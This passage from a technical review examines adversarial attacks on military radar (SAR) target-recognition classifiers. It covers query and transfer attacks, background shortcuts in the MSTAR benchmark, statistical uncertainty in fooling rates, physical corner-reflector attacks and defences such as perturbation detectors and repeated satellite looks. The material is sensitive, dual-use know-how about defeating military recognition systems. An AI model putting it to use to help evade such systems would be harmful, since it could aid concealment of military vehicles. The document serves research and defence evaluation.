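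STBA seems to contradict this, because with 10,000 queries it succeeded nearly every time against most adversarially trained networks, while its competitors mostly stayed below 70 per cent. The likely explanation is that adversarial training usually prepares a network for small changes in pixel brightness, and STBA can exceed these by moving a bright edge a fraction of a pixel. This is a concern for radar operators because bright scattering centres on dark ground produce large differences in brightness when they move.

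An operator can also make the answers less informative. Adding random noise to each score would spoil finite differences, which depend on the small gap between two scores. The attacker could average the answers to repeated queries, but reducing the random error to a tenth takes 100 repetitions of each image. One gradient of an 88 by 88 chip would then take about 1.5 million queries. Djilani and colleagues describe defences that add noise to the input, to the network's internal features or to its scores. Returning only labels is simpler, but label-only attacks still work with more queries. Noisy scores may help less against an attacker who copies the model from varied images.

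### Who could query a military classifier?

Peng and colleagues see no realistic way for an attacker to query a high-stakes SAR target recognition system. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* also assumes that the attacker can't query the classifier, and calls this scenario extreme. The assumption is reasonable for a classifier that runs only inside a military network.

It would be weaker for a product with several users. A company that sold radar image analysis online would have to answer its customers' queries, and one of those customers could be an attacker. He would face fees, usage limits and a record of his queries. The owner of an exported system would avoid most of these obstacles, because he could run it as often as he liked without the supplier noticing. The same would be true for someone who captured a system, even if encryption prevented him from reading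 the weights.

If a firm sold similar classifiers to two armed forces, an attacker with access to one could query it without limit and use the results against the other. The attack would still have to transfer between the two models, but they might share an architecture and much of their training data. Using separate training data for each customer would reduce this risk, though nobody seems to have measured by how much for radar classifiers.

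Without any of these openings, an attacker might still learn something from how an opponent reacts to vehicles he puts on display, but at one satellite pass a day, 1,000 queries would take almost three years. The radar would also record a different image on each pass, while the attacks in this section assume that the victim receives exactly the image the attacker chose. A few dozen reactions could at best help him choose between patterns computed in advance. To reliably distinguish a pattern that works on 60 per cent of images from one that works on 30 per cent, he would need about 40 trials of each.

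## What can MSTAR and similar small benchmarks show?

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies on SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR. SAMPLE's real images also come from the MSTAR measurements. Tests on these images can prove that a weakness exists and show which of two attacks works better under the same conditions. They can't give an attack's success rate against a classifier whose radar, class list or processing chain is unknown, because the images cover too few vehicles and places, and classifiers trained on them partly recognize a vehicle by the ground around it.

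### Ten vehicles on grass

The public MSTAR set has 14,557 images but very few vehicles. *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO and very deep multi-canonical correlation* (2021) lists three vehicles each for the BMP2 and T72 classes, with different serial numbers, and one entry for each of the other eight classes. Peng's group used one vehicle per class, ten in all. One radar made all the images. The programme collected them on three grasslands, but most of the public ones come from the same location.

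The two-degree difference in depression angle between the training and test images changes little. A vehicle 2.3 metres high casts a shadow about 7.5 metres long at 17 degrees and 8.6 metres long at 15 degrees, a difference of about five pixels.

Some studies make the task even easier. Zhang and colleagues split the MSTAR images at random, with three training images for every test image. When a vehicle's images are ordered by viewing direction, about 94 per cent of the test images (1 − ¼ × ¼) are therefore next to at least one training image. The study's eight networks classified between 96.2 and 99.7 per cent of the test images correctly.

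Training on the same data makes networks alike even if their architectures differ. Two networks that each classify 97 per cent of the test images correctly must give the same answer on at least 94 per cent. This agreement alone does not align their gradients, since on SAMPLE the surrogate with the best recognition had the worst transfer. But both networks also learned from images of the same T72, with its own hatches, dents and equipment, on the same field. If both rely on a detail peculiar to this tank or this field, a perturbation that disturbs it can fool both. Training a surrogate on another T72 somewhere else would not teach it to rely on that detail.

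### Recognition from the ground alone

The link between vehicle and ground on MSTAR has been a known problem for two decades. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that Schumacher and two co-authors showed that several recognition methods reached high scores by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions.

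In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained the network AlexNet on MSTAR and then blacked out parts of the test images. The table shows the percentage of images the network still classified correctly, for all ten vehicles and for four of them.

| Visible parts | All vehicles | BTR70 | T72 | ZSU234 | ZIL131 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 98 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
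| Vehicle and clutter | 65 | 98 | 94 | 72 | 74 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33 | 5 | 17 | 99 | 34 |
| Shadow and clutter | 27 | 29 | 0 | 4 | 97 |
| Vehicle only | 34 | 6 | 16 | 99 | 36 |
| Clutter only | 23 | 70 | 0 | 4 | 97 |

Hiding the background clutter lowers the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. The network recognizes the ZSU234 from the vehicle alone, but it recognizes the BTR70 far better from the clutter alone than from the vehicle alone. Belloni and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between training and test backgrounds.

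The 97 per cent for the ZIL131 truck is weaker evidence. The group suspects that the network may answer "ZIL131" whenever it is unsure. Without the truck, the score for clutter alone is only about 14 per cent, little better than guessing. Blacked-out images are also unlike anything in the training set, so the mask probably causes some of the errors.

Other experiments avoid this problem. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* cites one in which a network trained on clutter alone classified over 40 per cent of the images correctly, where guessing would give about 10 per cent. In another, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent after the researchers swapped the clutter in the test images. The vehicle alone contains enough information for classification, because a third experiment reached 97.2 per cent with images of the target only, presumably after training on such images.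 Networks trained on the whole chip can also use the clutter, so they don't have to rely on the vehicle alone.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much each region contributes. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. Let v be the network's score for the correct class when only some regions are visible and weak noise replaces the others. With T for the vehicle, S for the shadow and C for the clutter, the clutter's Shapley value is

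φ(C) = ⅓ [v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙ [v(T, C) − v(T)] + ⅙ [v(S, C) − v(S)] + ⅓ [v(T, S, C) − v(T, S)]

The clutter's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when the clutter is uncovered, taken over all six orders of uncovering the three regions. Suppose the score is 0 with nothing visible, 4 for the vehicle alone, 2 for the clutter alone and 1 for the shadow alone. It is 9 for vehicle and clutter, 5 for vehicle and shadow, 3 for shadow and clutter, and 10 for the whole image. The clutter's value is then 3.5, or 35 per cent of the total. This is higher than the clutter's score alone because vehicle and clutter together score 9, while their separate scores add up to only 6.

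In eight networks trained on MSTAR, clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. It was highest in a small version of ConvNeXt, where the vehicle's share was only 27 per cent. Clutter had a larger share than the vehicle in the four largest networks. These were also the four that started from weights trained on photographs, although Li's group found that such weights reduced ConvNeXt's reliance on clutter. All eight networks classified at least 92.8 per cent of the test images correctly, so their accuracy did not reveal how much they relied on clutter.

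Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to brightness. They defined the signal-to-clutter ratio in decibels as

SCR = 20 · log₁₀(average vehicle pixel / average clutter pixel)

The ratio differs between classes but is similar in the training and test images of each class, so a network can use it as a clue to the class. When the group rescaled the clutter to give every image a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, the clutter's share fell. The larger networks still used the clutter, apparently by recognizing its texture, which rescaling does not change.

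*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the researchers planted a shortcut by adding class-dependent speckle to the clutter in images from eight MSTAR classes. A classifier trained on these images was 99.86 per cent accurate on test images with the same planted speckle, but only 82.18 per cent accurate on the original ones. Testing only on images with the same shortcut as the training set therefore can't reveal that the classifier depends on it. Tying a single background pixel to the class was enough to lower accuracy on the original images to 92.68 per cent, compared with 99.05 per cent after normal training.

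### How a shared shortcut could raise transfer

A brightness clue is easy to attack. Suppose the vehicle's pixels average 0.25 and the clutter averages 0.06, a ratio of 12.4 decibels. Brightening every clutter pixel by 16/255 doubles the clutter's average and lowers the ratio to 6.2 decibels, far outside the range that Li's group used to even out the classes. If the surrogate and victim models both rely on this ratio, the same change to the clutter can fool both, whatever their architectures.

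The linear approximation of transfer gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose half of the victim's gradient is on the clutter, and the surrogate's signs match 70 per cent of that half and 55 per cent of the other. The signs then match 62.5 per cent of the whole gradient, so the transfer attack has 25 per cent of the white-box effect. If the victim had learned from images of different ground, and the signs on the clutter matched only by chance, the overall match would be 52.5 per cent and the effect 5 per cent. With these invented numbers, four fifths of the transfer attack's effect comes from the shared ground.

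Kim and colleagues found that changes to the background transferred far better than changes to the vehicle, which fits this account, though the background also covered a much larger area. PGD succeeded less often on SAMPLE when the surrogate was trained on simulated images, and this may have a similar cause. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf warn that SAMPLE may have the same background problem as MSTAR, and a surrogate trained on simulated ground can't learn the clues to a target's class that real ground contains.

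A shortcut can also lower an attack's measured success rate. If a network recognizes the BTR70 by the ground around it, an attack that changes only the vehicle will often fail. Zhang and colleagues call this "negative robustness", because the network appears robust only because it relies on the wrong part of the image. Training on varied ground might make a classifier easier to fool by changing the vehicle, even if attacks on the clutter become harder.

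Li's and Belloni's groups measured recognition, not transfer, so the size of either effect is unknown. It could be measured by training surrogates and victims on three versions of MSTAR: the original chips, chips with the ground removed, and chips with the ground swapped at random. If transfer between networks dropped sharply on the last two versions, the shared ground would explain much of the published success.

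### How certain is a fooling ratio of 67 per cent?

The fixed perturbation that Peng's group computed from simulated images changed 67.0 per cent of ResNet50's answers on 1,000 MSTAR images. If those images were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000) = 0.015

and the 95 per cent interval would be about 67 plus or minus 3 points.

The results on the 1,000 images are not independent. The images show ten vehicles, 100 times each, so neighbouring views are on average less than four degrees apart. Each image combines echoes from an arc of about three degrees, and many of the same corners reflect in the next view, so an attack that works on one view will often work on its neighbours. If the attack always succeeded or failed on groups of five neighbouring images together, the test would contain only 200 independent results and the interval would be plus or minus 6.5 points.

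The differences between vehicles matter much more. Statisticians describe such clustering with the formula

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

where n is the number of images, m the number in each cluster and r the correlation between results in the same cluster. With r = 0, all 1,000 images count. With r = 1, the test is worth ten images, one per vehicle.

The published rates for the best cosine pattern can be used to estimate the effective sample size. Averaged over eight victim models, these rates have a standard deviation of 31 points between vehicles. If the ten vehicles are treated as a random sample of the types an attacker might want to protect, the standard error of the 64.6 per cent average is 31/√10, or 9.8 points. With only ten values, the 95 per cent confidence interval is plus or minus 22 points, or roughly 42 to 87 per cent. A sample of 24 independent images would give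 the same standard error, so the estimated effective sample size is 24, which corresponds to r = 0.41.

The right interval depends on which vehicles the result is meant to cover. The narrow interval is nearly right for new images of the same ten vehicles on the same ground, apart from the effect of neighbouring views, because the test includes all ten and the differences between them add no uncertainty. The wide interval is a better guide for other types of vehicle. The test can't provide an interval for a different T72, because it includes only one.

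Even the wide interval may be too narrow, because the rates of different classes depend on one another. A pattern that pushes images towards "T72" works on howitzers partly because the victim model has a T72 class, so removing that class could change the results for all the others. The interval also assumes that the vehicles were chosen at random, whereas MSTAR has six tracked military vehicles, three wheeled carriers and a truck.

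### Comparing two attacks

Testing two attacks on the same images removes much of this uncertainty, because the same vehicles are difficult for both. Suppose attack A fools a network on 670 of 1,000 images and attack B on 640. If the attacks were tested on different images, A's lead of 3 points would have an interval of plus or minus 4.2 points, even assuming independence, and B might be the better attack.

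If both attacks used the same images, only the images on which they disagree matter. Let a be the number that only A fools and b the number that only B fools. The standard error of the difference is

√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

If A alone fools the classifier on 50 images and B alone on 20, A leads by 3 points, plus or minus 1.6. If the numbers are 200 and 170, the totals are still 670 and 640, but the interval is plus or minus 3.8 points and the lead could be due to chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper publishes only the two totals. Papers should also break down the results by vehicle, because if all 50 images show the same howitzer, A may have no advantage on anything else.

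Training also introduces chance. A network's weights depend on its random start and on the order of the training images, so the same attack can transfer well from one trained copy of ResNet-18 and less well from another. On SAMPLE, the main result for Peng and colleagues' improved ResNet-18 surrogate was about two points above its average over five runs, and the reported gains of several radar attacks are only three or four points.

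Suppose attack A's lead over attack B averages 3 points, with a standard deviation of 4 points between training runs. The 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 5.0 points with five runs and 2.9 with ten, so ten runs are just enough to show that A is better. Testing 10,000 images on one pair of networks would not help, because it would not measure the variation between training runs. Researchers would need to retrain both the surrogates and the victims for each run, and test both attacks on the same networks.

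### From one set of conditions to another

Researchers don't need a representative sample to prove that a weakness exists. AConvNet made no errors under plain noise, but a fixed perturbation computed without any real images fooled it on more than a third of the MSTAR images. This shows that a radar classifier can be vulnerable to such an attack, however unusual the dataset is.

Rankings of attacks are less reliable. PGD did better than the universal attack DF-UA when the ResNet-18 surrogate was trained on SAMPLE's real images, but worse when it was trained on the simulated ones. The victims, attacked images and budget were the same. A ranking on MSTAR therefore applies only to the conditions of the test, and a new dataset could reverse it.

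An attack's success rate on a small benchmark is the result least likely to carry over to other data. ATRNet-STAR, a dataset from Liu and colleagues, shows how strongly classifiers depend on their training conditions. It contains 194,324 images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, which the group collected from a drone between 2023 and 2024. The images come from a city, a factory, a woodland, a sandstone site and a site with bare soil, and the vehicle is not always centered. The radar used two frequency bands, X and Ku, and four polarizations, which are combinations of transmitted and received wave orientation.

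The group trained ten networks under one set of conditions and tested them under another, without any attack. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. Guessing would give 2.5 per cent.

| Difference between training and test images | ConvNeXt | Best of ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| X band to Ku band | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| One polarization to the other three | 83.1 | 84.6 |
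| Depression angle of 15 degrees to 30 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Depression angle of 15 degrees to 60 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Azimuth of 0–60 degrees to all others | 21.1 | 29.0 |
| Open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5 | 33.6 |

Changing the depression angle by 15 degrees reduces the best network's accuracy by a third, and MSTAR's usual test changes it by only two degrees. New surroundings reduce accuracy even more. The best network in that test, HDANet, also learns to separate the vehicle from the ground, which suggests that the other networks relied too much on the background here as well. The training sets for the harder tests were smaller than for the random split, but this can't explain most of the losses. Networks trained on 27,711 X-band images did well on Ku-band images, while those trained on 19,584 images of open ground failed in other surroundings.

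These figures show that networks trained in different conditions learn different things about the same vehicles, though they do not estimate attack success. A surrogate and a victim trained on separate data may therefore have less in common than two MSTAR networks. An attack's effect is also hard to measure when the victim already misclassifies most images, because its error rate would be high with or without the perturbation.

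### A stronger test

A better experiment would separate what the attacker has from what the victim has. The table compares the usual MSTAR test with such an experiment.

| | Usual MSTAR test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | The same ones for surrogate and victim | Different vehicles of the same types |
| Ground | The same grassland | Different sites |
| Radar and processing | One radar, identical chips | Different bands or resolutions, separate cropping and scaling |
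| Class list | Identical | Partly different |
| Victim models | Available while researchers tune the attack | Held back until the attack is final |
| Control | Often none | Noise of equal size, smooth noise and a plain brightening of the ground |

Researchers should change these conditions one at a time before changing them together. If the transfer rate fell from 50 to 10 per cent after everything changed at once, nobody would know whether an attacker needed the right vehicle, the right field or the right radar. Brightening the ground is a useful control because it needs no surrogate. If it caused as many errors as the computed pattern, the attack's success would come from the brightness shortcut.

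Holding back the victim models prevents researchers from using the results to choose the attack's settings or surrogate. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf make a related criticism of recognition research, where everyone knows the MSTAR test images in advance and can tune a method to them. They propose a fixed benchmark with secret class labels. For attacks, an independent group could keep the victim models secret and run each submitted attack once.

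MSTAR itself allows a small version of this test. For the T72 class, one could train the surrogate on images of serial number 132 and the victim on images of number 812, then attack images of number S7. BMP2 is the only other class with three vehicles.

The Military Ground Target Dataset, which Belloni's group used alongside MSTAR, separates training and test conditions better. It contains laboratory radar images of three model vehicles, with different backgrounds and turret positions in the training and test sets. Without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), AlexNet was 95.5 per cent accurate on MSTAR but only 78.5 per cent accurate on the laboratory data. With augmentation, it was 98.2 and 92.5 per cent accurate. Augmentation therefore made much less difference on MSTAR, although the augmentation for the laboratory data also included added noise. But three scale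 models are too few for an attack study.

ATRNet-STAR is the most promising public dataset for a larger test. *SAR-GTR* (2025), an early study that used it, describes MSTAR as too small and idealized to validate current recognition methods. Neither that study nor *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* tested attacks, and neither did Liu and colleagues. One could train surrogates on X-band images from the sandstone site and victims on Ku-band images from the factory, since both sites have all 40 types. Changing only the site or only the band would show how much each affects attack transfer.

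Such a study would have to avoid the dataset's own clustering problem. The sandstone site has 768 images of each vehicle, but only 48 different views (four depression angles and twelve directions). Each view appears in two bands, four polarizations and two image formats. If researchers randomly assign 70 per cent of the images to training, there is a 97 per cent chance that the training set contains the same view as a given test image in another polarization. They should split the images by view or, better, by site.

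If the rates vary between vehicles as much as they did on MSTAR, having 40 types would shrink the interval for other vehicles from plus or minus 22 points to about 10. The dataset apparently has only one vehicle of each type, so it can't show whether an attack developed on one car works on another of the same model. Researchers could approximate this test by using the dataset's 21 subclasses as the classes and training the surrogate and victim on different models within each subclass, such as different mini cars.

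Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that nobody can test every surrogate an attacker might use. They propose choosing a few that differ widely in their similarity to the victim, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA takes every pair of images in a set, measures how similar each network's internal responses to the two images are, and compares these similarities between the networks. The result lies between 0 and 1.

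Cox and Bunzel recommend at least three surrogates, preferably five or more. At least one should have a CKA with the victim of about 0.55 or higher and at least one about 0.35 or lower, because most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. The tester measures how well attacks from each surrogate transfer, then fits a regression to estimate the risk from other surrogates. This requires access to the victim model, so only the operator can do it.

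The proposal includes no experiments, and radar data could expose two weaknesses. CKA gives a pair of networks the same score whichever one is the surrogate, but on SAMPLE, attacks from ResNet-18 fooled ConvNeXt more often than attacks from ConvNeXt fooled ResNet-18. The thresholds may also need adjusting, because networks trained on the same ten vehicles could look more alike than networks trained on varied photographs. Peng and colleagues' eleven SAMPLE victim networks, with known transfer rates from three surrogates, would allow an easy first test of whether CKA predicts transfer on radar images.

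## What else would an attack on a fielded system need?

Nearly all the attacks described so far change the pixels of a stored image, which an adversary on the ground cannot reach. He can only change what the radar records, by altering the vehicle, placing objects near it or transmitting a signal. He also cannot choose the direction from which the radar views the scene. Some simulated attacks of this kind fool unseen networks about as often as changes to pixels do. But according to *SAIPAS*, whose latest version dates from October 2026 or later, nobody has published a validated test with a radar in flight.

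### From echo to pixel

A pixel's brightness is the strength of the sum of all echoes from one patch of ground. Echoes are waves, so the sum also depends on their phase, the point in its cycle at which each wave arrives. If the existing echoes add up to a strength c and the attacker adds an echo of strength a, the new pixel value can lie anywhere between

|c − a| and c + a

With c = 0.30 and a = 0.06, the pixel ends up between 0.24 and 0.36. At MSTAR's wavelength of about 3 cm, moving the source of the added echo 8 mm closer to the radar is enough to take the pixel from one extreme to the other, because the wave travels the distance twice. Changing the viewing angle by a degree or two can have the same effect.

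It is therefore hard for an attacker to plan a small change to a given pixel. The effect of a strong echo is more predictable. Adding 0.50 to a patch of dark ground at 0.06 gives a value between 0.44 and 0.56, which is bright anywhere in that range. PGD's patterns, however, need small changes with the right sign on thousands of pixels, many of which have to get darker.

The attacker also can't set neighbouring pixels independently. MSTAR's pixel spacing is finer than its radar's resolution, so the echo from one small object spreads over several pixels.

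Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, object that attack methods designed for photographs don't link the altered pixels to a radar signal. They call attacks that add realistic-looking reflections to a finished image "pseudo physics". Such attacks start from a single still image and don't model how the perturbation changes as the target moves. Ruan and colleagues make much the same criticism in their survey and propose two ways to introduce a perturbation into the real imaging process: changing how the target scatters the radar's pulse, or transmitting interference with finely adjusted strength and phase.

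### Changing what the radar receives

Most simulated physical attacks use corner reflectors, metal plates at right angles that return a bright, compact echo. They are cheap and need no power. The simulations usually represent them as extra scattering centres, and the MSTAR experiment added one to three.

An equation can place a scattering centre at points in the image where a real reflector would not work. *SAIPAS* points out that the method in Peng and colleagues' scattering-model paper may place centres in the vehicle's shadow, where there is no radar energy to reflect. In Peng and colleagues' small test with one added centre, the most successful searches began on the vehicle or its shadow, so some of that success may depend on positions in the shadow.

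Cui and colleagues change the vehicle's surface instead. They model the vehicle digitally as thousands of small surface elements, each with its own reflection and scattering coefficients. The method adjusts these coefficients, simulates the radar image and keeps the changes that increase the classifier's loss. They report that the attack is over 30 per cent more effective than digital attacks on convolutional networks and over 13 per cent more effective on transformers, and that it transfers between networks and viewing directions.

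However, the comparison with digital attacks is uneven. The method moves the vehicle's coefficients towards those of the surrounding ground, so at the extreme the vehicle would reflect like the ground it stands on. A classifier would then fail because it could barely distinguish the vehicle from the ground. This is ordinary camouflage and needs no knowledge of any network. It is also unclear whether anyone could make a surface with the computed properties. Cui and colleagues call their adversarial examples "real physics", but the radar is a simulator that uses reflection formulas from optics.

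The last option is to transmit a signal or change the echo electronically. Peng and colleagues (2024) suggest that existing jamming tools, such as screens that switch the phase of the reflected wave, could put their digital perturbations into a radar image, but they didn't test this. *SAIPAS* describes the technology behind such surfaces as still developing. Peng and colleagues also say that a physical perturbation requires detailed knowledge of the viewing geometry, the reflective properties of the target and its surroundings, and the radar's settings, including how it forms images.

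### Scattering centres computed on simulated images

Peng and colleagues (2024) tested added scattering centres under the strictest form of transfer they had studied. They took 100 images from SAMPLE, ten of each vehicle, and used a ResNet-18 trained only on simulated images to compute three centres for each. They then added the centres to the matching real images and tested networks trained on real data on the altered images.

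The table gives the success rates in per cent, next to those of PGD at 16/255 from the same kind of surrogate. "Improved" means the group had applied its transferability estimation method to the surrogate.

| Victim model | Three centres | Three centres, improved | PGD | PGD, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 31 | 40 | 22.1 | 44.5 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 28 | 35 | 18.6 | 29.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 28 | 19.9 | 35.6 |
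| VGG16 | 25 | 38 | 21.5 | 49.1 |
| Average | 26.3 | 35.3 | 20.5 | 39.7 |

Limiting the attacker to three bright points weakened the attack surprisingly little. With the ordinary surrogate, the scattering centres did slightly better than PGD, which could change every pixel. The difference of six percentage points is not conclusive, because a rate of 26 per cent on 100 images has a standard error of over four percentage points and the PGD figures come from all 1,345 images. A scattering centre can also change a pixel by far more than 16/255. The gain from the improved surrogate is better established, because the success rate rose against all four networks.

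The experiment has no control with three centres of the same strength in random positions, so some of the 26 per cent may be due to the classifiers' reaction to any unexpected bright point. The attacker also had the advantage of knowing the angle, because each real image had a simulated partner from the same direction.

### An attacker who does not know the angle

*SAIPAS* removes the second advantage. For each vehicle, its attacker looks for a single arrangement of a few corner reflectors that works from all directions. The Adelaide University group computed each reflector's echo from the physics of its plates, passed it through a model of the radar and its image processing, and added the result to real MSTAR images. They chose each arrangement using views roughly ten degrees apart and tested it on the remaining images, which cover the full circle and up to four depression angles between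 15 and 45 degrees.

With four reflectors, the attack fooled AConvNet on 69.1 per cent of the images it had classified correctly, averaged over the ten vehicles. Four reflectors in random positions, which also covered all directions, fooled it on only 7.4 per cent. So most of the effect came from the computed arrangement, not from simply adding bright points. This comparison with random positions is a better control than most studies of SAR attacks provide.

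A corner reflector is bright over about a quarter of the circle, so three reflectors leave about a quarter of all directions uncovered. The attack with three reflectors succeeded 40.7 per cent of the time. Even if every attack from the uncovered directions failed, the success rate from the other directions would be about 54 per cent, so the uncovered quarter explains only some of the failures. Eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2 per cent, but they take more work and are easier to notice.

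An attack succeeds much more often when the attacker knows the radar's viewing angle. When the attacker knew it exactly, the success rate reached 99.2 per cent with a single reflector, although this was measured on the same images used to choose the reflector's position. The rate was 47.3 per cent when the attacker's estimate could be wrong by up to 45 degrees. According to *SAIPAS*, earlier physical attacks all assumed a known angle, so their success rates are little guide to how they would perform against a radar that could approach from any direction.

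The group then tested arrangements computed on one network against others. It used AConvNet, AlexNet, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50, and every network served as both surrogate and victim. The results depended strongly on the pair:

- Arrangements computed on AConvNet transferred well. They fooled AlexNet on 76.9 per cent of the images, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself.
- Arrangements computed on the other networks lost some of their effect on unseen victims.
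- MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker used.

AConvNet's success as a surrogate fits the theory that simpler networks produce more transferable attacks, but it is only one network and differs from the others in much more than size. The figure for AlexNet is also hard to interpret on its own, because the 7.4 per cent for random reflectors applies to AConvNet, and AlexNet may react more strongly to any bright point.

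MobileNetV2's resistance is unexpected, because it was among the networks most easily fooled by plain noise in the 2022 experiment on MSTAR. *SAIPAS* trained its networks on shifted, rotated, rescaled and noisy copies of the images, which may have made MobileNetV2 sturdier. Or a network might be sensitive to faint changes across the whole image but tolerate a strong change in one place. Either way, an operator can't choose a resistant architecture from a list, because the ranking changes with the training and the type of attack.

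The next table compares the transfer tests that limit the attacker to added reflections.

| Test | Surrogate's training data | Viewing angle | Success on unseen networks (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three centres on MSTAR | Same real images as the victim | Known | 25.7 |
| Three centres on SAMPLE | Simulated images | Known | 26.3 |
| Three centres on SAMPLE, improved surrogate | Simulated images | Known | 35.3 |
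| *SAIPAS*, AConvNet to AlexNet | Real images from MSTAR, like the victim's | Unknown | 76.9 |

The last figure is for a single, favourable pair of networks, while the others are averages. More importantly, the *SAIPAS* attacker has real images of his vehicle from all sides, taken by the victim's own type of radar, and the SAMPLE attacker knows the angle. An attacker in the field would probably have neither advantage, and no test in the table removes both. One cannot estimate the combined loss by multiplying the two separate losses, because a surrogate trained on simulated images might be more misleading from some directions than from others.

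### What a simulation leaves out

The *SAIPAS* group's reflection model is the best-tested part of its work, since its predictions for single corner reflectors agree closely with measurements. The rest of the attack has only been simulated, and the group lists several simplifications. The simulation ignores pulses that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle's hull. It also ignores the vehicle blocking the radar's view of a reflector, which probably makes the attack look more effective than it is. Finally, it leaves out deviations from the planned flight path and the roughness of real surfaces.

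MSTAR stores brightness on a relative scale, so its images don't show how bright a reflector of a given size would appear next to a tank. The group assumed that a reflector's peak would be half the brightness of the vehicles' brightest pixels, on average. If the real value were much lower, the same arrangement of reflectors might have little effect.

The search can also put a reflector where a crew could not accept it, such as in front of a sight or on a moving part. Some of the reflectors are placed on the ground, so the arrangement loses its effect when the vehicle drives away from them. The attack in *SAIPAS* therefore suits a parked vehicle whose crew has time to prepare.

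*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* maps the changes in the image to properties of the radar echo and checks that an attack with physical properties can arise within the signal-processing chain. This is also a simulation. It shows that the perturbation is compatible with how a radar forms images, but not that anyone could produce it outdoors.

A measured trial need not be very large. If computed arrangements fooled a classifier on 26 per cent of images and random ones on 7 per cent, about 60 independent images of each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Neighbouring views are not independent, so a real trial would need more images, and preferably several vehicles and sites. It should also include a camouflage net and a few reflectors placed by common sense, because an army has no reason to compute an adversarial arrangement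 if simpler measures hide the vehicle equally well.

Military institutions are interested in the subject, but their interest doesn't show that an attack would work in the field. Most of Peng's 2024 group works at China's National University of Defense Technology, and the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported *SAIPAS*.

### Before and after the classifier

A fielded system makes its own chips by searching a large scene for possible vehicles and cutting out the area around each one. It then scales the pixel values before passing the chip to the classifier.

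A physical attack is less sensitive to cropping than a pattern that covers the whole chip, because a reflector next to a tank appears next to the tank in any crop. But many detectors flag points brighter than their surroundings, so added reflectors could reveal a vehicle the system would otherwise miss. The bright points could also shift the centre of the crop.

Scaling can change a perturbation drastically. Suppose the system converts brightness to decibels before classification. Raising a dark pixel from 0.05 to 0.113 adds about 7 decibels, while raising a bright one from 0.90 to 0.963 adds only 0.6. Both changes stay within the usual limit of 16/255 on the original scale, but in decibels the first is twelve times as large as the second. An attacker who computed his pattern on a surrogate with linear scaling would have put much of his effort into pixels that now hardly matter. Speckle that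 differs from one image to the next would weaken the pattern further, as the tests with multiplicative noise on MSTAR suggest.

The operator can also look for the attack itself. Su, Quan and colleagues used object-detection networks to find the point at which a perturbation becomes noticeable (*Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR Based on Joint Misleading and Fidelity Optimization*). They computed digital perturbations on several surrogates together. The attacker and victim had separate halves of MSTAR, but both halves showed the same vehicles on the same ground. The table gives the setting that best balanced attack success against discovery for each detector.

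| Detection network | Size of the perturbation (scale of 0 to 1) | Classifier's remaining accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 0.031 | 28.8 |
| DETR | 0.033 | 25.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.045 | 12.4 |

If the size means the largest change to a pixel, these settings correspond to budgets between 8/255 and 12/255. The budget of 16/255 in most of the transfer experiments would then be too large to escape any of the three detectors. But even under the strictest detector, the classifier failed on about 71 per cent of the images. A detector therefore limits a digital attacker without fully stopping him, at least when he can tune his perturbation to it. The test doesn't cover reflectors, which change a few pixels strongly, and it doesn't show whether an attacked vehicle would still be detected as a vehicle.

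### More than one look

An operator who doubts an image can take another. In June 2025, the company ICEYE operated 48 radar satellites and Capella Space operated seven, according to *SAIPAS*. A vehicle that stays in one place may therefore appear in many images from different directions.

Suppose the operator investigates whenever the classifier labels one of three images differently from the others. The attacker then needs all three labels to be wrong. If each image independently had a 26 per cent chance of fooling the classifier, all three would fool it less than 2 per cent of the time. At 77 per cent per image, the figure would be about 45 per cent. The chance of success is lower still because the three wrong labels would also have to match.

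Treating passes as independent may overstate the operator's chance of identifying the vehicle. A satellite that returns on the same track images the vehicle from nearly the same angle, so a reflector that fooled the classifier once will probably do so again. Passes in different directions help the operator most, because an attack tuned to one angle is weakest against them. A universal arrangement like the one in *SAIPAS* reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because its success still varies with direction.

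Fooling radar and other sensors at the same time is harder than fooling radar alone. If a reflector makes a tank look like a truck on radar, the tank still looks like a tank in a photograph, and the reflector is visible too. Clouds, darkness or a lack of cameras may prevent a comparison with photographs, and armed forces rely on radar most in these conditions.

*SAIPAS* argues that because people find radar images hard to interpret, the operator probably relies on algorithms, so an attacker has less need to make changes inconspicuous. This is plausible when a system sorts thousands of chips a day and nobody looks at most of them. It is less convincing for the few images that lead to an important decision. An analyst who can't name a vehicle may still notice an isolated bright point that vanishes from one view and reappears elsewhere in the next. The many errors that a fixed pattern produces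 could also make the operator suspicious.

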